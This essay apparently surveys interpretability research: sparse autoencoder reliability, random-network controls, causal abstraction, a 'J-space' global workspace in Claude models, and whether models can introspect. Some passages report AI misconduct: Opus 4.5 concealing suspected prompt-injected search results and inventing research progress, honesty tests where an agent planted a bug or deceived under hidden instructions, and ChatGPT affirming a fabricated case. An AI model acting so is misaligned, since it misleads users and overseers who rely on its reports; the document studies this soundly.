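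The skull network is very different from a language model. Its training covered every pixel, so the copy never faced a new case, where a shared mechanism for both halves would have helped. The researchers' language-model example is also old. GPT-3, from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but in all three trials it gave ten as the total for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such errors become subtler or disappear as models grow, but they argue that a model can behave perfectly and still be fractured inside, as the skull network was.

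That is possible, but then only experiments inside large models can support the hypothesis, and some of these are evidence against it. In Arora and colleagues' test on state capitals, for example, changing a single neuron altered the answers to most of the questions, which would not have happened if the model had a separate mechanism for each state.

### Partly random autoencoders score almost as well

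Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a language model, so researchers judge sparse autoencoders by indirect scores. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether good scores mean that an autoencoder has found the right features.

The researchers began with artificial data whose true features they knew. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, each representing a feature, and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them. Some features were common and others very rare, as in real text. The researchers then trained four designs of autoencoder, giving each the correct number of features and the correct average number active at once. All four explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active for every input, recovered 43 per cent of the true directions. The other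 three recovered between 7 and 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common.

Rare features were only part of the difficulty. When the researchers made every feature equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, but the other designs recovered almost none while still explaining about two thirds of the variance. With thousands of directions packed into 100 dimensions, many wrong sets can add up to roughly the right point.

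The second experiment used real activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with baselines that each had a random part which training could change only slightly or not at all. The baseline that came closest to the ordinary autoencoders could adjust each feature's direction, but only within a set distance of a random starting direction.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random baseline |
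|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a known concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The interpretability score is the usual test of how well a feature's description predicts where the feature is active. The causal editing score is high if, for example, copying feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say its people speak French.

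The features with random starting directions could still learn a good deal. Each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it could turn by up to 37 degrees. That is enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a target originally at right angles to it, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the causal editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. The experiment therefore shows that the usual scores hardly change when features have to stay well away from where training would put them, not that random features are as good as learned ones. Korznikov and colleagues present it as a criticism of the scores, not of autoencoders in general.

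Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar gap when they varied the amount of training data. Autoencoders trained on 5 million tokens scored close to those trained on 500 million on many standard measures. But for one design, only 2 per cent of the features learned from 5 million tokens closely matched a feature learned from 500 million. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did.

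### Same data, different features

The features an autoencoder learns depend partly on its random starting weights, even when the data is the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in these weights. When each autoencoder learned about 131,000 features from one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features were shared across runs. Paulo and Belrose conclude that such a set of features is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a list of the features the model truly uses.

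The features an autoencoder finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second autoencoder on the directions that a first one had found. Features from large dictionaries often broke down into combinations of features from a smaller dictionary, so they were not basic units. They also found that the dictionaries were incomplete.

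Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a partial defence. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature had a close match in the other runs. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs, and about a tenth reappeared in 5 per cent or fewer. Removing the stable features damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to word fragments and punctuation.

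As a group, the unstable features occupied a limited region of the activation space that was much the same from run to run, so they were not just noise. In the alarm network, one autoencoder might return the count c and the difference d, while another returned two different directions in the same plane. To test whether this could explain the instability, the researchers built artificial data with 80 features pointing freely in 32 dimensions and 20 more that all lay in a single plane. The 80 reappeared in almost every run, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

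This defence works better for regions than for concepts, because someone who knows which plane contains the count still has to find the right line in it. Stability also doesn't guarantee that a feature is correct, since a method can return the same wrong answer every time. An older autoencoder design was much more stable than TopK in these tests, but it explained less of the variance.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

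In 2009, neuroscientists showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while scanning its brain. The standard analysis found spots where activity seemed to track the emotions in the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from neural networks. In one, a probe on the language model BERT could tell positive from negative film reviews with some success, even though all the model's weights were random.

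In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the models' trained weights with random ones and ran the autoencoders on the result. In many settings, descriptions of the features found in the random models scored about as well as descriptions of features from the trained models.

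This is probably because random weights still turn the same word into similar numbers each time. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for "Tuesday", and the description "the word Tuesday" will be accurate, but it describes the text rather than anything the network has learned. When the researchers gave each word fresh random numbers every time it appeared, the scores dropped almost to chance. They also found that features in later layers responded to a wider range of words in trained models, but remained specific to one word or a few in random models.

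An untrained network is therefore a useful control, and stability across runs does distinguish it from a trained one. When Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-2 random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, although the descriptions of features could still score highly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends more specific controls, such as scrambling only one block of a network or using a partly trained version. A feature for "Tuesday" would survive many of these changes, but a feature that is supposed to show how the model plans a rhyme should be missing from a version that can't yet rhyme.

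### What causal tests can and cannot settle

Changing a network's internal states seems to be a way to test which abstractions it uses, because a description of the text alone would not predict the effects. Under *causal abstraction*, the formal version of this idea, a network implements an algorithm if changing a state in the network has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable in the algorithm. Researchers need an *alignment map* to translate between the network's states and the algorithm's variables. For the alarm network, the map rotates the axes to convert h1 and h2 into c and d, then rotates them back after an edit to give the new activations.

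In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed the map to be any reversible function, however complicated. They proved that, under certain assumptions, any algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with any network that performs the task. They assumed that different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer, and that at every layer some activation leads to each possible output. They also assumed that the possible inputs can be listed and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

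The map can then carry out the algorithm itself. Since each input produces different activations, the map can recover the whole input from them, compute the answer the algorithm would give after the change, and choose activations that make the network give that answer. The network only has to pass on an answer that the map has already computed.

Sutter and colleagues showed that real maps can learn to do something similar. They gave Pythia models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. With a very flexible map, a model with 410 million parameters matched this algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training, even when its weights were random. The model started to learn the task only after about 3,000 training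 steps.

Restricting the map prevents much of this. Maps that could only rotate the axes matched the algorithm well in the fully trained model, and during training the match improved roughly as the model did. But this restriction assumes that concepts are straight directions, and language models arrange some concepts, such as days of the week, along curves, which a simple map may miss. A more flexible map could find them but may also find concepts that aren't there, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between simple and flexible maps.

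Testing the flexible maps on new examples exposes at least some of the spurious matches. The maps failed on names that were not in their training data. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs.

Most of the causal tests described earlier used single directions or fixed groups of neurons, so the theorem is not a reason to dismiss them. The 159 matches that Méloux and colleagues found are a bigger problem, because they did not need a complicated map. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes such cases to *overdetermination*, in which several mechanisms are each enough to produce the same behaviour. The paper proposes using a wider range of more targeted interventions.

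### The case that there is something to extract

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the search for a network's own explanation. Their *Explanatory View Hypothesis* holds that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. They argue that trained networks can handle new cases only because the networks have picked up regularities in their training data. A regularity can be stated more briefly than the cases it covers, so a network that generalises should contain some compact structure. They accept, however, that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty shortcuts.

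They also propose a stricter standard for explanations. An explanation is *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the network, as TREPAN's trees mostly did. It is *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. Many rival accounts of the XOR network would do badly by this standard, because a circuit that leaves out half the neurons cannot reproduce their activations.

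The standard has its own problems. An account of the alarm network would have to include the difference d, which has no effect on the output. Comparing the steps of an explanation with activations also requires translating between them, so the difficulty that Sutter and colleagues describe returns unless only simple translations are allowed.

The argument from generalisation is stronger evidence that something compact exists than that people could understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat the second claim as a conjecture, the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*, and argue that the field cannot succeed unless it is true. The network that added numbers with waves is some evidence for the conjecture, since researchers eventually understood its method.

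Another reply is to allow more than one correct explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simplified model that should answer a stated set of questions within a stated margin of error. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying entities but predict the same experimental results. This approach works well for predicting or controlling a network, but less well for self-explanation. If two equally good accounts of a decision cite different concepts, a model that learns to report one of them will be wrong according to the other.

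### Evidence that would decide the issue

Explanations that fit every ordinary input equally well may still predict different effects from an edit. For example, the neuron that adds up alarms A and B might be the only input to the rest of the network, which acts when exactly one alarm is on. Changing the neuron's output from 1 to 2 then changes what the network does, so "A or B" is an inadequate label, because it treats both values as "yes". Changing the output from 0 to 1 also changes what the network does, so "A and B" is inadequate too, because it treats both values as "no". The network is using a count. If no possible edit could distinguish two explanations, the remaining disagreement would be more about wording than about the network.

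Researchers could also test extraction methods by building a realistic network that uses concepts they choose, hiding the list from a second team and measuring how much of it that team recovers. The artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues had known features, but no network was using them.

For ordinary language models, the optimists need the same concepts to appear across separate runs and methods, but not in untrained or partly trained controls. The concepts should also predict mistakes that nobody has seen yet, as the bracket circuit did for Gao and colleagues. The sceptics' case would become much stronger if the number of explanations passing all these tests kept growing with model size.

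Researchers could test for fracture separately by finding the state that holds the total when a model counts bricks, changing it, and then making the same change while the model counts apples or chickens. If the same edit shifts the answer correctly in every case, the model has a single concept of number for these tasks. If each kind of object needs a different edit, "the model counts" fairly describes its behaviour but not a single concept of number inside it.

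## How much of its own processing can a language model report?

People could agree on which abstractions a network uses and still disagree about which of them it can report. The alarm network, for example, uses a count that it cannot report.

The most extensive experiments on this question come from Anthropic. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) argues that Claude models can report, call up on request and silently reason with a small set of internal states, while most of their processing happens outside this set. The researchers mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

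Gurnee and colleagues took the idea of a shared workspace from *global workspace theory* in neuroscience, which goes back to Bernard Baars in 1988. In this theory, the brain is a collection of specialised processors that work in parallel and largely independently, for example on recognising faces or keeping balance. At any moment, a little of what they produce enters a shared workspace with limited capacity, which broadcasts it to all the other processors. People can talk about what is in the workspace because the processors that produce speech receive it too. A workspace would give a common format to Minsky's agencies, which otherwise have to model one another from outside. The theory is also an account of consciousness, but the experiments test only *access*, meaning which information a system can report and use freely. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether any experience goes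 with it.

### The Jacobian lens

The researchers began with the model's ability to report. For each word, they looked for the direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to say that word, immediately or later.

Take the residual stream at one layer and one token, and call this list of numbers h. If we change h by a small amount δ, the change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the stream at the final layer, both at that token and at later ones. When δ is small enough, doubling it doubles the shift, so a table of numbers, J, describes the relationship:

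shift at the final layer ≈ J × δ

J is a Jacobian, a table in which each entry measures how much one number in the final list changes per unit of change in one number in h.

A Jacobian J computed from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to name a concept with effects specific to that prompt. Suppose pushing the model's activations along one direction raises the score for "France" by 0.1 on every prompt, and raises the score for "Paris" by 2 on the one prompt in a thousand that asks for the capital. On that prompt, the direction seems to stand for "Paris". Averaged over all thousand prompts, however, it raises "Paris" by only 0.002 and "France" by 0.1. To remove such prompt-specific effects, Gurnee and colleagues average J over token positions, over the later positions that a change can reach, and over a thousand prompts resembling the model's training text, which gives one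 table for each layer.

To read an activation, the *Jacobian lens* multiplies it by the averaged J, which skips all the remaining layers. It then applies the model's own last steps, a rescaling and a table W that gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

scores = W × norm(J × h)

Sorting the scores gives a ranked list of words. The product W × J also gives every token its own direction at each layer, called its *J-lens vector*.

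The logit lens, an older tool, leaves out the Jacobian, J, and so treats the middle layers as if they used the same coordinates as the last one. It works well near the end of a model and badly in earlier layers. The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output from each layer, so it shows the answer too early. On a question that required identifying Mars before answering "red", the tuned lens showed "red" from 38 per cent of the way through the model, while the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

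### A tenth of the variance

A model has more tokens in its vocabulary than numbers in its residual stream, so a weighted sum of enough J-lens vectors can match almost any activation. Measuring how much of an activation a few of them can account for is more informative. The *J-space* is the set of all activations that are weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest such sum, and the remainder is what is left after subtracting it.

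In the middle layers, about 25 vectors at a time typically stood out from random directions. Together they explained at most 10 percentage points more of the variation in the activations than random directions would.

This doesn't mean that a model can report a tenth of what it does, because variance measures how much the numbers move, not how many concepts they carry or whether those concepts matter. In the alarm network, the difference d makes up a third of the variance but has no effect on the output. Some of what lies outside the J-space is bookkeeping. When the researchers compared sparse autoencoder features with the J-lens vectors, the features that matched no small set of words included one for the first digit of a page range in a citation and another for the variable in a countdown loop.

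But activity outside the J-space also includes most of the model's representation of ordinary concepts. The researchers prompted the model with "Tell me about" followed by a concept, recorded the activation just before it answered, and subtracted the average for other concepts. Typically, only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance in the result lay in the J-space. A concept can therefore be reportable even though most of its representation lies outside the J-space, so the researchers had to run experiments to find out what each part does.

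### Reporting a concept and holding it in mind

In one experiment, the model had to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered "Soccer", that word was high on the lens's list. The researchers then measured how much of the activation lay along the vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby". When they swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the model answered "Rugby" instead.

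The researchers repeated this swap across fourteen categories, such as countries and animals. Swapping J-lens vectors put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 88 per cent of the time. Swapping only the J-space part of the concept's own representation worked 59 per cent of the time. Swapping the rest of that representation, scaled up to the same size, worked 5 per cent of the time, and not at all once they stopped the change from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

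This result follows partly from how J-lens vectors are defined. They are the directions that make a model say a word, so what remains after removing them should have little direct effect on whether the model says it. The experiment shows that the lens works as designed. Showing that these states affect anything besides what the model says would require other evidence.

Some evidence comes from asking the model to hold something in mind. Sonnet 4.5 was asked to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits, and in the middle of "crookedly" the lens showed "orange". When the side task was to work out 3² − 2, the lens showed "nine" and, at later layers, "seven". Neither side task appeared in the copied sentence.

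It is less clear how much control this shows. Mentioning a concept in the prompt, with no instruction, brought it into the J-space nearly as often as telling the model to concentrate on it. Telling the model not to think about the concept hardly reduced how often it appeared. Telling the model that the concept was irrelevant to the task reduced this well below the level for a bare mention, so the wording has some effect beyond priming.

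A further test compared the J-space with the remainder. The researchers showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine the code was Python. "Python" rose sharply in the lens's list. The output of a probe for Python code that ignored the J-space barely changed, although it changed a great deal for real Python code. The researchers found the same pattern for verb tense, part of speech and capital letters. The instruction seems to have changed what the model was ready to say about the code without changing how it represented the code.

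### Silent steps

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens showed it in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the model, its answer changed from 8 to 6.

Across 50 such questions, this kind of swap produced the matching answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answers, which suggests that a later step uses the animal to work out the number of legs. If the swap worked only because the vector for "ant" contained a little of "6", and the model was not using the concept of an ant, both swaps should have started to work at the same depth.

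The researchers then looked for the hidden concept without the lens. They averaged activations over differently worded prompts that implied the same concept, such as China, and split the average into its J-space part and the remainder. On 90 questions, swapping the J-space part changed the answer to match the swapped-in concept 61 per cent of the time, even though that part held only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance. Swapping the remainder worked 28 per cent of the time, and 6 per cent when they held the concept's J-space values fixed.

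The paper's most important result for self-explanation is that, in these questions, the part of a concept that the model could report also accounted for most of the concept's effect on the answer. The definition of the lens does not guarantee this.

If a workspace broadcasts its contents, one edit should also work for many purposes. The researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the workspace on prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model answered Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) points out that if each type of question drew on its own stored version of the country, the edit should have changed at most one answer. By this test, the model's concepts of countries are not fractured.

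Gurnee and colleagues tried 192 swaps, covering four kinds of concept and sixteen questions about them, and 76 produced the matching answer. Doubling the strength of the edit raised this to 101. At normal strength, swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 cases, while swaps between number words never worked. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-space before the edit. The researchers suggest that the model may do sums with small numbers outside the J-space, or that its working representation of a number may not match the vector for the number's name. Their experiment can't distinguish these explanations, so it leaves open whether the model has a single, reusable concept of four.

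### What a model can do without the J-space

In other experiments, the researchers looked for processing that does not depend on the J-space. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage followed by different tasks, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" at the question's tokens.

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
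| Name the country's currency before the euro | peseta | franc |
| Continue the passage | in Spanish | in Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts the passage | yes | yes |

The pattern was similar across eight passages. Every task requires information about the language, but the model takes it from the J-space for only some of them. The swap did not change the passage itself, so the model may have used the passage to identify the language when it continued the text.

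Line length, which language models track to predict line breaks, is an even clearer example. While the model was only continuing a text, no numbers appeared in the lens, yet the lines broke in roughly the right place. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and the model answered "46". Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer to "65". When they asked for the number's first letter, the same edit changed the answer from "F" to "S".

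A question can therefore make information reportable that the model normally uses without being able to report. This helps with explanation, but a question asked after a decision may bring a fact into the J-space that was not there when the model made the decision. An answer of "46" would be correct, but it would not show that the model had "46" available to report when it broke the line.

In the broadest test, the researchers suppressed the whole J-space by removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. With the widest range, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Sonnet 4.5 could still answer multiple-choice exam questions, judge whether a review was positive, tell whether a sentence was grammatical and find an answer in a passage, all about as well as before. In translation, summaries,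 analogies, trivia and sonnets, it fell well below Haiku 4.5, a smaller model with its J-space intact. Accuracy on school maths problems fell less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the surviving abilities as automatic and the damaged ones as flexible. The boundary isn't obvious in advance, since exam questions and trivia both draw on stored facts, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot predict which side a new task will fall on. They suggest that automatic tasks could be defined as those that don't need the J-space, but then the claim that automatic tasks don't need it becomes true by definition. So nobody can yet say which kinds of decision a model should be able to explain, and a well-practised decision may leave nothing in the J-space to report.

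A model may also leave things out of its report even when it has the access it needs to report them honestly. In one audit, Opus 4.5 searched for recent interpretability research and received fabricated results saying that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The model's reply mentioned neither the results nor its apparent suspicion, and instead described research progress that it had made up.

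### Training what a model would say

If a model reasons with the same internal states it would use to generate text, changing the text it would generate in a situation should change how it reasons there, even if it never generates that text. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction with *counterfactual reflection training*.

Researchers had Haiku 4.5 start on ten thousand tasks and cut each attempt off at a random turn. They added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" and the model wrote a short reflection using twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave. The researchers then removed the principles and trained the model to produce the reflection from the task and the question alone. They did not train it on any of the actions in the task.

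In the tests that followed, nobody interrupted the model or asked it to reflect. In one set, the model had to take over from an AI agent and write a progress report, using one of 27 long records in which the agent had failed to find a software bug and had planted one itself. In another, the model was given 100 professional roles with a hidden instruction to deceive, such as exaggerating legal risks to earn higher fees. A language model graded each answer from 0 (honest) to 1 (deceptive).

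| Test | Original model | After training | After training, with ethical words suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Deceptive roles | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the J-space before the model wrote anything. The last column shows the results of suppressing the J-lens vectors for such words. On the planted bugs, suppression removed nearly all the improvement and had no effect on the original model. On the deceptive roles, it also made the original model worse, from 0.38 to 0.48, so some of the trained model's rise may not be specific to the training.

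*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects responses that Anthropic invited from outside experts. In one, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind admires the training result but thinks several theories of how language models work could have predicted it. Training on ten thousand reflections on honesty might make a model more honest in general, even if there is no special link between speech and silent reasoning. Training another copy on the same reflections attached to unrelated tasks would help distinguish these explanations.

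The result also complicates training models to report on themselves. Teaching a model to give certain reasons may cause it to act on those reasons. Its reports would then accurately describe the model that training produced, rather than the one researchers set out to understand.

### What the lens can miss

The lens has one vector for each token, so it can show only concepts that fit into a single token. "Photosynthesis" shows up as "phot", and a reader has to guess the rest. Gurnee and colleagues built an extension that averages activations from passages about to end in a chosen word. This handles longer words, but someone has to list them beforehand. Even with a perfect list, "spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear side by side without any sign of how the model relates them. At some positions, the researchers cannot make sense of the top words.

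The lens also shows results but not the methods that produced them. When Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 rose to the top of the list in that order, but the list didn't show how the model had added or multiplied. MYCIN, by contrast, could cite both a conclusion and the rule behind it. A model that could report everything in its J-space might list its intermediate conclusions and still have to guess how it reached them.

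In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens shows mostly noise. These layers may contain nothing the model could report, or they may contain reportable content in a form the lens cannot read. To look for a change at that depth without using the lens, the researchers replaced the name of a country in a sentence with a blend of two countries' input vectors, in varying proportions. In the early layers, the activation shifted gradually with the blend. From about 38 per cent of the way through the layers, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. The model's processing therefore does change at about the depth where the lens starts to work, but this does not show that the earlier layers hold nothing reportable.

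A deeper limitation is that the researchers selected states for their effect on words, so the method would miss a workspace for things that have no words. Their observation that the model's workspace is made of words is partly a result of this selection. The lens's results also depend on the model's vocabulary. Alibaba's Qwen models have single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". Nanda and two junior researchers found that in Qwen 3.6 27B, the lens showed such phrases on ambiguous sentences, for instance when a line break suggested that apparent prose might be a poem. Nanda suspects that other models have similar states, but no single token that would reveal them.

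### Is it a workspace?

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed the neural version of global workspace theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux, discussed drafts of the work with Anthropic and suggested further tests. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they distinguish *global availability* from *self-monitoring*. They think the J-space provides global availability, which means that a system can select a piece of information and use it flexibly. They see only preliminary signs of self-monitoring, which means that the system gathers information about itself, such as its errors and the limits of its knowledge.

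One possible sign that a model notices its own failures comes from telling it not to think about a concept while it copies a sentence. The forbidden concept usually appeared in the J-space anyway, and the word "damn" also appeared there on 82 per cent of trials. "Damn" never appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues caution that the instruction itself might bring up the word, in which case it would not show that the model had noticed its failure.

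Dehaene and Naccache also compare the J-space with the brain. Information enters the human workspace abruptly, in a step called *ignition*, and they originally saw no evidence of this in Claude. The blended-country experiment, which Gurnee and colleagues added later, shows something like ignition. The J-space also seemed to hold 25 items, while people can hold only three or four in mind, but many of the 25 words are facets of one idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time across all the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer.

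According to the theory, the brain should have dedicated workspace neurons with long-range connections, whereas the J-space consists of directions across the same units the model uses for everything else. Brain activity also circulates, which can sustain a thought. A language model passes information through its layers once per token, so it can continue a line of thought beyond that pass only by writing something down or looking back at earlier tokens.

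Psychologists treat the ability to avoid an obvious response as a sign of conscious control. Gurnee and colleagues tested this ability in a language model. They gave it sentences that implied a country, such as a description of a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and asked it to name either that country or a different one. Removing "France" from the early part of the J-space hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country. The model apparently needs early access to the concept to avoid saying it, but not to say it.

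In another of the invited commentaries, Butlin and colleagues, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, accept that Claude has a privileged set of states but are not yet convinced that these form a single system. Each state might become reportable and influence later processing in its own way. The states might look alike mainly because the lens picks out directions with large effects. Gurnee and colleagues found some shared mechanisms, including a small group of attention components that copy J-space contents from one token to another, but Butlin and colleagues consider this inconclusive. If there is no single system, showing that a model can report the steps of a sum does little to show that it can report its reasons for refusing a request.

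Nanda's team also tried to reproduce the main experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, with mixed results. Swapping the concept the model was about to report had a weak effect in the right direction, and instructions to hold something in mind worked moderately well. The tests on hidden steps in translation and on recognising misspelt words succeeded, but those on planned rhymes and arithmetic failed. In two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept changed answers, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. The vectors for an intermediate concept such as "France" and an answer such as "Paris" may have been similar, so the team could not conclude that Qwen was using France as a step. Nanda remains persuaded that models store intermediate concepts in something like a working memory. He thinks his team's failures may reflect experimental error or a less capable model, and that the two-step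 questions Qwen could answer were probably too easy to reveal whether it used intermediate concepts.

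## Do a model's statements about itself depend on its internal states?

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel processes, one that estimates the sum and another that works out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 and 9 make 15. Combining the two gives 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

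The model got the sum right but explained its method incorrectly. It probably learned to add by predicting the results of sums, and to explain addition by predicting what people write about it. Ordinary training does nothing to make the explanation match the method. Anyone who knew only the question and the answer would have given the same explanation, much as observers in Nisbett and Wilson's studies explained other people's judgments the way those people did themselves.

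### Is an explanation just another run of the model?

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that this failure is general. When a user asks a model to explain an earlier output, producing the explanation is "simply another execution of the language model", which predicts words to suit the new request as it did for the first. A real account of the mechanism would have to draw on the activations, weights or training data behind the first output. Sarkar reasons that if the model has no access to these while it writes, its explanation cannot reflect them.

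Sarkar calls such statements "exoplanations" and gives the example of New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT answered that it was.

A model explains its earlier output by running again, but within the same conversation the new run can use more than the text. Attention lets it read activations at the positions where the model produced that output, so some information about how the output arose is still available. This access is limited because each layer can read only what the model had computed by the same depth at earlier positions. Only the last few layers can read a state that forms near the end of the network, which leaves little computation for turning it into words. Experiments are needed to determine whether a model uses this access.

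Lindsey (2026) ran one such experiment at Anthropic, described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He made Claude Opus 4.1 appear to have given the out-of-place reply "bread", then asked whether the reply was intentional. The model normally answered that it was an accident. In other runs, he also added the activation pattern for bread at positions before the word, and the model answered that the reply was intentional. The text was the same in both cases, so the difference in the answers came from the earlier activations.

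This result refutes the claim that a model's later statement can never depend on the states behind its earlier output. It doesn't make the model's explanation of how it adds any more accurate. It also shows that a model can be misled about itself, since "I meant to say bread" was true only of a state that Lindsey had planted.

### What should count as introspection?

Lindsey sets four criteria for a model's description of its own internal state:

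- *Accuracy*: the description is correct. The account of carrying the 1 fails here.
- *Grounding*: the description depends causally on the state, and would change if the state changed. A model may correctly describe itself as a transformer-based language model only because its training taught it that phrase.
- *Internality*: the causal route runs inside the network and not through the model's own words. A model that rereads its strange replies and concludes that someone has manipulated it does not meet this criterion.
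- *Metacognitive representation*: the model registers something *about* the state before reporting it. Suppose researchers stimulate neurons that push a model towards the word "love", and it completes "I am thinking about" with "love". It may have registered nothing about itself before that word came out.

Lindsey does not claim to have shown the fourth directly. He tests for it indirectly by asking questions whose answers the state cannot supply by itself. Pushing the model's state towards "bread" can make it say "bread", but there is no obvious reason the push alone would make it say "yes" when asked whether it notices an unexpected thought.

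Other definitions compare the system with an outsider. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) requires a process that yields information about internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The rule list for the four alarms shows how much the definitions differ. When it prints "c = 3", the statement is accurate and grounded, but a bystander who sees the alarms can add them up with as little computation, so the list has no privileged access to its count.

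Song and colleagues tested language models on their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. Models could appear to introspect under a looser definition of introspection while failing a stricter one, because a high temperature makes text more erratic, which any reader can notice.

The stricter demand matters to someone deciding whether to ask the model or study it from outside. A user who only wants a true account of a decision needs accuracy and grounding, whether or not an outsider could have given the same account.

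### Can a model beat an outsider?

*LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) introduced the comparison between a model's predictions about itself and an outsider's. The researchers trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They trained a second model to predict the first, using records of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, but only on simple tasks.

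That is evidence about ordinary processing, since nobody altered the activations. But the model could have succeeded by silently working out what it would answer and then identifying the relevant property of that answer. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that such a simulation uses privileged access without representing anything about the model's own states.

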